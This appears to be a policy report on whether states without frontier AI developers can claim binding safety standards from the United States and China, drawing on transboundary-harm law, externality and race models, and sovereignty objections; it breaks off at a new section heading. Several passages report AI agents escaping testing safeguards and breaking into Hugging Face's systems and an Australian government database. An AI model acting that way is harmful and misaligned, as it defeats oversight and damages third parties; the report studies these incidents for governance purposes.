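# Cross-border AI risk and the claims of states without frontier AI to binding safety standards

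## The argument and the terms it needs

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Nearly all of the few companies that build these systems are in the United States and China, but a serious accident with one could hurt people in any country. Some governments and legal scholars conclude that states without such companies are entitled to demand binding safety standards from the states that host them. Opponents reply that each state regulates its own industry, and another group of states gives access to the technology priority over restraints on it. The dispute also involves a much older body of international law, which developed from disputes over smelter fumes and shared rivers.

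### Who builds frontier AI, and who would bear an accident

In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed to assess the science. Computing power is even more concentrated. The United States had 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries had 10%.

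"Notable" is a loose term. Researchers curate the dataset behind the count by hand, including a model for a state-of-the-art result, historical significance or heavy citation. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of a yearly index that uses the same dataset, warns that the dataset is not a census. A snapshot from February 2026 had only 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, with five from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The ranking has stayed the same as the curators have added entries and the numbers have changed.

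Epoch AI, the research group that keeps the dataset, also combines benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a comparison that includes models up to December 2025, the highest-scoring model at any time since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. Although only the United States leads by this measure, it is more useful to count both countries as leading states when discussing accidents, because a Chinese developer could probably match a dangerous American system within about a year if the gap holds. In this report, a *leading state* is one whose territory hosts developers of frontier AI, at present mainly the United States and China.

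Britain and France are borderline cases under the definition. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom. France has Mistral AI, which builds its own general-purpose models, but the company's Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135 on the index in May 2025, while OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, scored about 147.

The present debate centres on *loss of control*, an accident in which an AI system acts outside anyone's direction and nobody can readily stop it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses almost the same definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel issued that statement after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in summer 2026. It warns that a local failure could spread across borders. The panel does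 not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as a sign that these systems will stay controllable.

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, and about 83% live outside China. If the harm from a runaway system fell evenly across the world's population, most of it would fall outside the developer's country, whether that was the United States or China. But the harm might be uneven. The United States has 5,427 data centres by Stanford HAI's count, more than ten times as many as any other country, so an accident that spread through computer networks could well hurt Americans first. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, however, considers the global South especially vulnerable to misuse of AI because many countries there have little capacity to limit the damage.

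Lawyers use the term *transboundary harm* for damage in one state from an activity under the jurisdiction or control of another. The *risk externality* of an activity is the part of its expected harm that falls on people who have no say in the activity and are not paid to bear the risk. In a hypothetical example, a training run has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $2 trillion accident, so its expected harm is $2 billion. If three quarters of the damage would fall on people abroad who had no say and were not paid, the foreign part of the externality is $1.5 billion. Those people lose nothing in 999 runs out of 1,000, which is one reason the externality is easy to overlook.

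### Germany, Singapore and Kenya

A *non-frontier state* is one that hosts no developer at the leading edge of AI. The term covers nearly every member of the United Nations, and these states have little else in common. The leaders of Germany, Singapore and Kenya all signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), but their countries are in very different positions.

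Germany belongs to the European Union, a large market with its own AI law. Singapore has a small market but a lot of expertise. According to Stanford HAI, it ties with Switzerland for the most AI researchers and developers per head, at about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a chapter on controlling highly capable systems and a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

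Kenya's exposure looks different. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that current models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. It also notes that a scam in East Africa might run through mobile money in a local language, where safeguards designed elsewhere fit badly. According to the Panel, 118 countries, most in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

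The three belong in one category because no authority in Berlin, Singapore or Nairobi can decide whether a laboratory in California trains its next model, or with what safeguards. The Panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models at all, so they could not check the result afterwards either. The argument for binding standards rests on this shared exposure, but the exposed states do not necessarily want the same things or have the same means of getting them.

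### The argument in five steps

Stripped down, the case runs as follows.

1. Developing frontier AI carries a risk of serious harm.
2. Much of that harm would fall outside the state where the development takes place.
3. A state that hosts a dangerous activity owes care to the people abroad whom the activity endangers.
4. Left alone, the hosting states take too little care.
5. The exposed states may therefore claim binding standards.

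The first two steps are matters of fact or forecast. In UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, says that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is weaker than a prediction of catastrophe, but it may be enough for the argument, which requires only a risk that a reasonable government would take seriously. Step 2 requires more, because a grave risk can still be confined mostly to the country where it originates.

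Step 3 has a close counterpart in law. Under the *duty of prevention*, a rule of customary international law, a state must take care that activities under its jurisdiction do not cause significant harm to other states. The standard is *due diligence*, meaning the care that a state could reasonably be expected to take. A state that took such care has complied even if an accident happens anyway. *What the law of transboundary harm requires* sets out this duty, and *Whether that law reaches AI development* addresses whether a rule that developed around pollution applies to software.

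Another route to something like step 3 starts from the right to life in human rights law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that this right obliges states to regulate AI against the danger of human extinction. They concede that scientists do not agree on the probability of that danger, so they rely on the *precautionary principle*, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They also acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal contours. Their conclusion falls short of step 3, because a general duty on states to regulate AI for the protection of human life does not by itself establish that the United States or China owes a duty to Kenya.

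Step 4 is a claim about incentives, and most of its support comes from the economics of the risk externality. The next section, *The case for the claim: leaders take too little care when others bear the harm*, covers this step.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the four steps before it. Someone could accept all four and still say that careless hosts should pay for the damage when it comes, and that nobody abroad has a right to write their safety rules. The argument needs a further premise, that rules are the proper remedy for this kind of risk, which is the subject of *Whether exposure to a risk gives a right to rules or only to compensation*. The sovereignty objection, in *The case against: sovereignty and consent*, challenges the same premise, since a state can owe care to its neighbours without having agreed to standards they set. *A third view: access to AI comes first* disputes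 the argument's priorities more than any of its steps. Even a sound claim may be worth little if nobody honours it, so *What exposed states obtained in earlier disputes* covers the record and *How standards could be made binding on the leading states and firms* covers the available means.

A *binding standard* is a safety requirement that its addressee is legally obliged to meet. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release are therefore made inside those firms. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they do so voluntarily and set the thresholds themselves, with no standardised evaluation or outside verification. A treaty ordinarily binds states, so a standard for an American laboratory would normally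 reach it through American law. An exposed state that wants the laboratory to change its practice therefore has to direct its claim at the American government first.

### What a state claims, and in what sense

"Claim" has a moral, a legal and a political sense, and people on all sides of this dispute switch between them. A moral claim concerns what one state owes another, whether or not any treaty or court recognises the obligation. A legal claim asserts that existing international law gives the claimant a right, which a tribunal with jurisdiction could uphold. Druzin and colleagues argue for a legal obligation. A political claim is a demand that a government backs with votes, market access or public pressure, and it requires no prior right. The General Assembly, for example, created its scientific panel without having to show that anyone had been wronged.

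A state's claim can hold in one of these three senses and fail in another. A state might have a strong moral case but no court to bring it to, or it might use political pressure to win a standard to which it had no legal or moral right. An objection that defeats the claim in one sense, such as that no treaty obliges the United States to accept foreign safety rules, may not defeat it in the others.

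Binding standards are only part of what states can claim. The easiest claim for the host to grant is for information, namely notice of dangerous work, test results and incident reports. Even this would be a change, because government experts now mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and companies largely design the evaluations of their own systems, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes.

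A claim to precaution goes further, requiring the host to make developers test, secure or limit their systems before anything has gone wrong. A demand for binding safety standards is usually a claim of this kind. The claim is more appealing because evidence of a danger may become clear only when it is too late to act on it, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* treats as the central difficulty for policymakers.

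Compensation comes after the harm. It suits damage that someone can measure and afford to pay for, such as the cost of restoring a hospital's computers, but not extinction. The last possibility is cessation, a demand that the host stop the activity. It burdens the host most, and a claimant who makes it will probably have to prove the most. A government may make several of these demands at once, but a good argument for one is often a poor argument for another. An exposed state could show that it deserves compensation without showing that it may halt a training run.

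### Responsibility and liability

International lawyers distinguish two grounds on which a state may have to answer for harm abroad: state responsibility and international liability. The names are confusingly similar, but an ordinary dispute between neighbours shows the difference.

Suppose a town forbids bonfires after dark. A man lights one at midnight, and the sparks burn down his neighbour's shed. Because he has broken a rule, the neighbour can insist that he put the fire out, keep to the rule in future and pay for the shed. A month later he lights another fire, at noon and with a bucket of water beside him, and a freak gust carries a spark that burns down the neighbour's new shed. He has done nothing forbidden. If the town also has a rule that whoever lights a fire pays for what it burns, he still owes the price of the shed, but the neighbour cannot make him give up bonfires.

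The midnight fire corresponds to *state responsibility*, which arises when a state breaks an international obligation and must then stop and make reparation. The noon fire corresponds to *international liability*, an obligation to pay for harm even when the activity was lawful. CCDCOE's *Transboundary harm*, an entry in a legal toolkit from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, makes the same distinction, basing responsibility on a wrongful act and liability on the harm.

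Responsibility and liability are harder to separate in real cases. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, fumes from a Canadian smelter had caused damage in the United States. The tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or allow it to be used, in a way that causes injury of that kind in another state. CCDCOE presents this as the leading case on liability, yet describes it as a failure to discharge a duty, which is a matter of responsibility. How far states must pay for blameless accidents without a special treaty remains contested. The clearest example of such a treaty is a 1972 space law convention, which makes the launching state pay for damage its falling objects do on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless.

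The distinction matters in practice for frontier AI. If a leading state supervises its laboratories with all the care that could reasonably be expected, and a system still escapes control and cripples a port in another country, the host has met the standard of due diligence and so has committed no wrong, at least under the duty of prevention. Only a rule of liability would help the port. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that scholars and institutions have done far more to prevent AI harm than to work out who pays for it, particularly when it crosses borders, and outlines a global scheme of compensation and accountability to fill the gap. Such a scheme would leave the host free to go on as before, provided it paid. An exposed state that wants to change how the laboratories work has to show that the host owes it a certain standard of conduct, or persuade the host to accept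 one.

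## The case for the claim: leaders take too little care when others bear the harm

In the autumn of 2026, governments, most of them without frontier laboratories, tried persuasion twice. Leaders from 20 countries issued a joint statement at the United Nations in September, and six governments signed a declaration with AI companies in Paris in November. Both times they described a danger and listed what they wanted done about it, but they did not explain why the leading states cannot be left to prevent an accident that would hurt them too. The economics of the risk externality provides the explanation.

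### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call at UN headquarters on 21 September 2026. It is less than a page long. The signatories point to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems, and they make three demands, in the text that the President of the Republic of Finland published:

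1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

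Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

The Jakarta Post reported that the leaders had urged "binding" safety measures, but the Call does not use that word. It does use "mandatory" in a demand on companies, but a company's own protocol cannot oblige it to do anything. A government would have to make the testing mandatory, and the signatories do not name one. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call establishes no agency, thresholds or testing regime. Governments would still have to negotiate these.

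The list published on 21 September has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the 20 countries are European. Kenya and South Africa are the only African signatories, and there are none from Latin America or South Asia. Together the 20 countries have about 500 million people, or 6% of the world's population, so the Call shows that the claim has supporters on several continents but is little evidence that the exposed states are united behind it. Other leaders can still endorse the Call.

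The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed the Call when it appeared. Their reasons seem to have differed. The Jakarta Post reports that President Donald Trump had vowed two days earlier not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. Stanciuc reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker his own global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20.

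UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call the same day. He urged member states to explore an international institution with the three functions in the third demand, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). His support gives the idea a place on the UN's agenda, but a secretary-general cannot require member states to act on it.

Some critics thought the leaders had asked for too little. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, told reporters that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the European Union and the American government could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives and fines in the billions. But his remedy relies partly on the American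 government, and the case for outside standards starts from doubt that this government will do enough.

The Call does not mention harm that crosses borders, but Lawrence Wong, the prime minister of Singapore, raised it when he explained why he had signed. In a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, he wrote that effective safeguards will require international cooperation because the risks cross borders.

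### The Paris call for AI safety and security

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) centres on the same idea. It states, "Frontier models transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact." The signatories conclude that the risks are "inherently global" and add that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone.

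President Emmanuel Macron of France convened the meeting behind it on 9 November 2026. Leaders of eight other states and the US Treasury secretary took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which relays a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories, along with ten companies and four civil-society organisations. All of those states except France had also signed the September Call. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom attended but are not on the list, although one Canadian report counted Japan as an endorser. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states might take different approaches to monitoring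 models, according to Libnanews (2026).

The Paris call is distinctive because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, so the exposed states obtained promises from American developers even though the American government did not sign. The developers promised to publish the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their systems, to let qualified outside experts evaluate them, and to build in ways to interrupt them. Governments and developers also agreed to work on a common evaluation framework, covering loss of control as well as malicious use, and to put the non-sensitive results in a public repository.

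ABC Color reports that the policymakers promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses national borders. This is the most relevant promise for states that fear an accident abroad. The policymakers want to protect the people affected and also give companies legal certainty, but those aims may conflict when someone drafts the rule.

Like the Call, the Paris text is a non-binding political statement. The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews, and BetaKit noted that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not joined. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, approves of the contents, but in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* he says such promises will not work without regulators to follow them up.

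The signatories in Paris speak of a "collective responsibility", which is milder than the claim this report examines because they do not single out the states that host the developers or accuse them of taking too little care. The global reach of the risk does not by itself show that host states will neglect it, so the claim also needs an account of what those states have to gain and lose.

### What a self-interested state would spend on safety

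Suppose a government decides how much to spend on making its laboratories safe. This spending, x, includes testing, security and whatever the country loses by waiting longer for a new system. With no spending, the probability of a catastrophic accident is p₀. Each further unit of spending removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so the probability becomes p₀·exp(−kx), where a larger k means that spending reduces risk more effectively. An accident would do total harm H, and a share s of that harm would fall at home.

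A government that cares only about its own people will minimise the cost of safety plus the expected harm at home:

x + s·H·p₀·exp(−kx)

It goes on spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm at home. In symbols, it sets the derivative to zero, which gives k·s·H·p₀·exp(−kx) = 1. Since p₀·exp(−kx) is the remaining risk, that risk must equal

1/(k·s·H)

A government that counted everyone's losses would do the same calculation with s = 1 and stop reducing the risk at 1/(k·H). The self-interested government therefore leaves a risk 1/s times as high. This ratio depends only on the home country's share of the harm, so estimating it doesn't require the initial risk, the total harm or the effectiveness of the spending, none of which anyone knows.

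If harm falls in proportion to population, the United States bears about 4.2% of it and China about 17%. For economic damage, shares of world output may be a better guide. The International Monetary Fund estimates that in 2025 the United States produced roughly 26% of world output at market exchange rates and China 17%. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, the figures are nearer 15% and 20%.

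| Harm falls in proportion to | Share falling on the United States | Risk left, as a multiple | Share falling on China | Risk left, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 4.2% | about 24 | 17% | about 6 |
| Output at market exchange rates | 26% | about 4 | 17% | about 6 |
| Output at purchasing power parity | 15% | about 7 | 20% | about 5 |

China's multiple barely changes with the measure used, but the American one ranges from four to 24. A rich country with a small share of the world's people has far more reason to prevent a financial collapse than one would expect from its population. Population is the better measure for an accident that kills people indiscriminately, and by that measure the United States falls furthest short, in the model, of the care that the world as a whole would want.

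An example with invented numbers shows what a multiple of 24 means in money. Suppose an accident would cost $2 trillion, the initial risk is 10%, and each $1 billion of safety spending halves the remaining risk. If the United States bore 4.2% of the harm and counted only that share, it would spend about $2.5 billion and leave a risk of 1.7%. If it counted all the harm, it would spend $7.1 billion and leave a risk of 0.07%. The additional $4.6 billion would prevent about $33 billion of expected harm, but only $1.4 billion of that would be American, so the extra spending would not be worthwhile for a United States that counted only its own harm.

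The exposed states, by contrast, would gain more than $31 billion if Washington spent the extra sum. They could cover its net loss of $3.2 billion and still be more than $27 billion better off. The model therefore shows that failing to spend the sum is wasteful, but it does not settle whether Washington or the exposed states should bear the cost, which depends on what rights each has.

### How much depends on the chosen form

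The exact ratio of 1/s depends on the exponential curve, in which the tenth billion spent on safety cuts the remaining risk by the same fraction as the first. If a government instead has to double its total spending to halve the risk, progress gets steadily more expensive, and the same calculation gives a ratio equal to the square root of 1/s. By population, that is about five for the United States and 2.4 for China. Even a government that cared about everybody would then stop earlier, and the gap between it and a selfish one would narrow.

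The multiple also shrinks when even the first dollar of safety spending prevents less than a dollar of harm at home. The selfish government then spends nothing, and the risk stays at its maximum, p₀. Because the risk can't rise further, the ratio falls below 1/s, even though the government is taking as little care as possible.

Governments also care somewhat about people abroad. A government that valued a dollar of harm abroad at ten cents would act as if its share of the harm were s + 0.1(1 − s), where s is its actual share. For the United States, with s based on population, that is about 14%, which lowers the multiple from 24 to about seven. The drop is large because far more people live outside the country than in it.

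Correcting a different assumption makes the figures worse. The model has a government choosing the level of safety, but private firms make most of the decisions. A firm worth $500 billion can lose at most $500 billion, whether its accident costs the world $2 trillion or $20 trillion. Unless the government regulates it, the firm bases its safety decisions on the share of the harm that it could be made to pay for, and for the largest accidents this might be smaller than the nation's share.

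So the figure of 24 should not be quoted as an estimate of how careless the United States is. In all these versions of the model, a host that ignores part of the harm never takes more care than one that counts all of it, as long as the host alone bears the cost of safety. Step 4 of the argument requires this, but it also requires the difference in care to be large enough to be worth an international dispute, which the model cannot guarantee.

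### Would the leaders' own exposure be enough?

An effect on outsiders can be large and still be irrelevant to policy, if the outsiders would want nothing changed at the level of care the actor has already chosen. For example, the owner of a ground-floor flat who mends a gas leak to save her own life also saves the people upstairs. Her decision affects them and they have no say in it, but they have nothing to demand of her, because she will mend the leak anyway. James Buchanan and William Craig Stubblebine distinguished such effects from policy-relevant ones in *Externality* (1962).

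Leading states might be in the position of the flat owner. The smooth curve above excludes this possibility because it assumes that safety can always be increased a little at a time, whereas many precautions are all-or-nothing. Suppose that a safeguard would prevent $100 billion of expected harm worldwide, of which 4.2% would be American. The United States would adopt it for its own sake at any cost up to $4.2 billion. Above $100 billion, it would not be worth adopting even for the world as a whole. National and global interests therefore diverge only if the safeguard costs between $4.2 billion and $100 billion. Keeping a system under test off the open internet may well be cheap enough for self-interest alone to justify it, but delaying a new model by a year probably is not.

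The objection is stronger for worse accidents. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess a new rule. At that rate, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $4,400 trillion, and removing even a 1-in-1,000 chance of it would be worth $4.4 trillion, around a seventh of annual US output. An American president could justify very strict rules without considering Kenya. The multiple of 24 would still apply, but to a tiny risk. If each $1 billion really did halve the risk, the United States would reduce the chance of extinction to about one in three million out of self-interest alone.

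Nothing in President Trump's stated opposition to AI safety measures resembles that behaviour. One possible reason is that his government thinks catastrophe is far less likely than the signatories of the Call do. In that case the two sides disagree about the evidence, and the externality explains little of their disagreement. Another possible reason is that restraint carries a risk of losing to China, which the model leaves out.

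### What winning a race is worth

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model such a rivalry in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team whose capability minus safety is highest finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows.

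Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the stronger one leads by a margin Δ. If the leader wins with safety level s, the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e). To overtake, the follower must set its own safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. It will do so whenever s − Δ is larger than s(1 − e), or equivalently whenever s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level of at most Δ/e, unless its margin is larger than e, in which case it can be perfectly safe.

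With a margin (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same margin, the chance falls to 60% if enmity is 0.5, and to zero if enmity is 0.2 or lower. These figures are not forecasts, because the scale is arbitrary and nobody can convert the seven months by which Chinese models trailed American ones into a value of Δ.

The model nevertheless shows why the leaders' own exposure to a disaster may not make them careful enough. A disaster leaves every team with nothing, so each team bears the harm in full and knows it. Teams still cut safety, because taking more care makes them less likely to win the race. A state's own exposure therefore restrains it much less when it fears a rival than when it acts alone.

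How well this model describes the United States and China is uncertain. Armstrong and his co-authors assume a race with a finishing line and an enormously important prize. If second place were nearly as good as first, enmity would be low, and so would the danger. There are signs of the pressure they describe. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all supported slowing AI development, the Straits Times reported, yet each continues to build. This is roughly what the model predicts, though the executives may have other motives for their statements.

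One of the results is awkward for the states behind the Call, because both the Call and the Paris text call for more disclosure. The danger rises as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own, since a team that does not know where it stands has less reason to gamble. Disclosing test results that reveal a safety flaw could help everyone, but a rival may also learn from them how close it is. An institution that received reports in confidence might avoid some of this danger.

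American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for AI concerns the day before the Call appeared, the Jakarta Post reports. A pact between the two countries would remove their motive to race each other, but it would leave most of the externality in place. Together they have about 21% of the world's people, so if they acted as one state that cared only about its own citizens, they would still accept almost five times the risk that counting everyone would justify. If harm were weighted by economic output at market exchange rates instead of population, the multiple would be a little over two. Exposed states would have much to gain from a bilateral deal, but also some reason to seek a say in its terms.

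### The same danger and different gains

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, reaches a related conclusion in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) without assuming a race. In his model, a society can use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Without the AI, consumption stays level. The society has to choose when to switch it off.

Another year of using the AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. The extra year is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, ten being the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. Jones estimates that a year of life is currently worth about six times a year's consumption, and this multiple rises as people get richer and extra consumption matters less to them. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption about how quickly extra consumption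 loses value, the society runs the AI for 40 years, multiplies its consumption by about 55 and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, the society stops after less than five years and accepts a risk of about 4%. The choice between a reckless policy and a cautious one therefore depends on small differences in how people value extra consumption, which no experiment can settle.

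Jones treats humanity as a single society, but his condition is easy to apply to two countries. Suppose the host's consumption grows by 10% a year and a bystander's by 5%, with the same 1% chance that everyone in both countries dies. The bystander's ratio of growth to risk is five, already below the threshold of six, so it would never have switched the AI on. The host would run it for decades. Both governments reason correctly, agree about the danger and are fully exposed to it, but they reach different decisions because the host gets more of the growth.

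This may be the best case for the claim, because it holds even if the leaders would suffer too. A host state can take a risk that its neighbours would refuse, even if it is careful and at least as exposed as they are.

### Benefits cross borders as well

The same calculation can also weaken the claim. If the bystander's consumption also grew by 10% a year, it would want what the host wants. Foreigners already use American and Chinese models and would share in any medical discovery, so when a host delays a model for safety, patients abroad also wait longer. Libnanews reports that Burnham expressed both support for cooperation on risk and hope for treatments for cancer and dementia.

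The safety model can account for this by assuming that every dollar the host gives up for safety also costs the rest of the world m dollars in delayed benefits. A government that counted everyone's gains and losses would then accept a risk of (1 + m)/(k·H), and the host's multiple would fall from 1/s to 1/(s(1 + m)). If the United States receives half of what AI yields, m is 1 and the multiple, measured by population, is 12. If it receives a quarter, the multiple is 6. If benefits are spread across the world exactly as the harm is, the two spillovers cancel, so the multiple is 1 and a selfish host takes as much care as the world would choose.

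The argument therefore depends on whether the gains are more concentrated than the danger. They very probably are for a loss of control that harms every country. Profits, tax revenue and any military advantage go mainly to the developer's country. People in Nairobi get something from a cheap and capable model, but hardly as much per head as people in California. The signatories of the Call evidently agree, since they ask for stronger oversight "without widening the gap" in access to the benefits. The comparison is closer for lesser accidents, because much of the damage might stay in the host country's own networks while the useful software spreads everywhere.

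The precaution a state demands also matters. Sharing an incident report does not delay anyone's access to medicine, so m is close to zero and the case for requiring it is hardly affected. Testing before release delays a model by weeks or months. A long halt to training would withhold from poorer countries any benefits the next models could bring, and governments that fear for their access to AI have that loss in mind. The leaders who signed the Call asked for tests, evaluators and reports, and did not ask anyone to slow down.

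## The case against: sovereignty and consent

A government could accept all of this economics and still deny that anyone abroad may write rules for its laboratories. The United States took that line at the UN throughout 2026. Its officials tend to run several arguments together under the heading of sovereignty, but the objection is stronger, and easier to assess, as four separate ones:

1. Territory: each state regulates the industry on its own soil.
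2. Security: outside standards and inspections expose secrets and help rivals.
3. Institutions: the international bodies that would set the rules may be slow, unskilled or under the influence of authoritarian governments.
4. Consent: a treaty binds only the states that join it.

### What American officials told the UN

In February 2026 the General Assembly approved its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, AP reported, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She added that her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The panel cannot regulate anyone, so the Americans were probably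 objecting to what it might lead to.

The Security Council's 23 September meeting on frontier AI was its first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told members that a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He advised other governments to do the same for their own people.

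Kratsios did not reject all regulation. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that he accepted international dialogue as long as it did not "drift towards global governance". The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had urged the Council earlier in the session to cooperate on the risks, so on this point the American government defended American companies' freedom more strongly than the companies did. President Trump repeated the position in November, telling Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

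### A state regulates its own industry

The territorial argument is partly about democracy. Americans can vote out a Congress that regulates AI badly, but they could not vote out a foreign government, such as Kenya's, that had a say in the rules. They would also suffer most of the lost jobs and slower growth caused by a bad rule. The same principle protects weak states, which have more reason than strong ones to fear foreigners rewriting their laws. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter recognises it by barring the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction.

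American officials also offer their own version of sovereignty to non-frontier states. In India in February, Kratsios said real AI sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology" (The Telegraph India, *We reject global AI governance*). A country that buys the best American system and adapts it to its needs gains some independence, but it gains no say in how the next system is trained or tested, which is what worries the exposed states.

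Kratsios's advice to other governments has the same gap. According to the Center on International Cooperation, on the day he gave it, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Even the strictest law on Australian laboratories would not have affected that agent.

The US government once made the territorial argument in its most extreme form. By the 1890s, farmers in Colorado and New Mexico were drawing so much water from the upper Rio Grande that little reached the Mexican side at Ciudad Juárez. Mexico protested, and in 1895 the US attorney general, Judson Harmon, advised that the United States owed Mexico nothing. He reasoned that a nation's sovereignty within its own territory was absolute and that any exception had to come from that nation's own consent. Applied to AI, what became known as the *Harmon doctrine* would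 allow Washington to let a developer expose people abroad to any risk.

Even the United States gave up the doctrine. In a 1906 treaty it promised Mexico 60,000 acre-feet of Rio Grande water a year, but insisted that it was not conceding any legal claim. By 1941 it had won damages from Canada, its upstream neighbour, in the Trail Smelter case. When another water treaty with Mexico came before the Senate in 1945, Dean Acheson of the State Department told senators that nobody could seriously urge such a doctrine any longer. The United States had good reason to drop it, because it lies downstream of Canada on the Columbia River, and Canadian officials were soon using much the same argument against it. In 1997 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention that requires states to share rivers equitably and to take care not to cause their neighbours significant harm. The United States voted for it.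 China was one of three countries that voted against it, and its delegate objected that the text did not affirm a state's territorial sovereignty over its stretch of a river.

Harmon's mistake was to consider only the sovereignty of the United States. Mexico was sovereign over its territory too, and the farmers upstream were changing what happened there. The Swiss jurist Max Huber set out the general point in the Island of Palmas award of 1928, which settled a dispute between the United States and the Netherlands over an island south of the Philippines. He wrote that sovereignty gives a state the exclusive right to act as a state within its territory, but also obliges it to protect the rights of other states there, in particular "their right to integrity and inviolability in peace and in war".

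Huber made this remark in a case about who owned an island. Nothing had crossed a border, and he did not say how much care one state owes another, so the award doesn't establish how the United States must supervise a laboratory. It does show why territorial sovereignty alone can't settle the dispute. If an American system disables a hospital in Nairobi, both countries can invoke it, and deciding between their claims requires another principle.

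### Secrets and rivals

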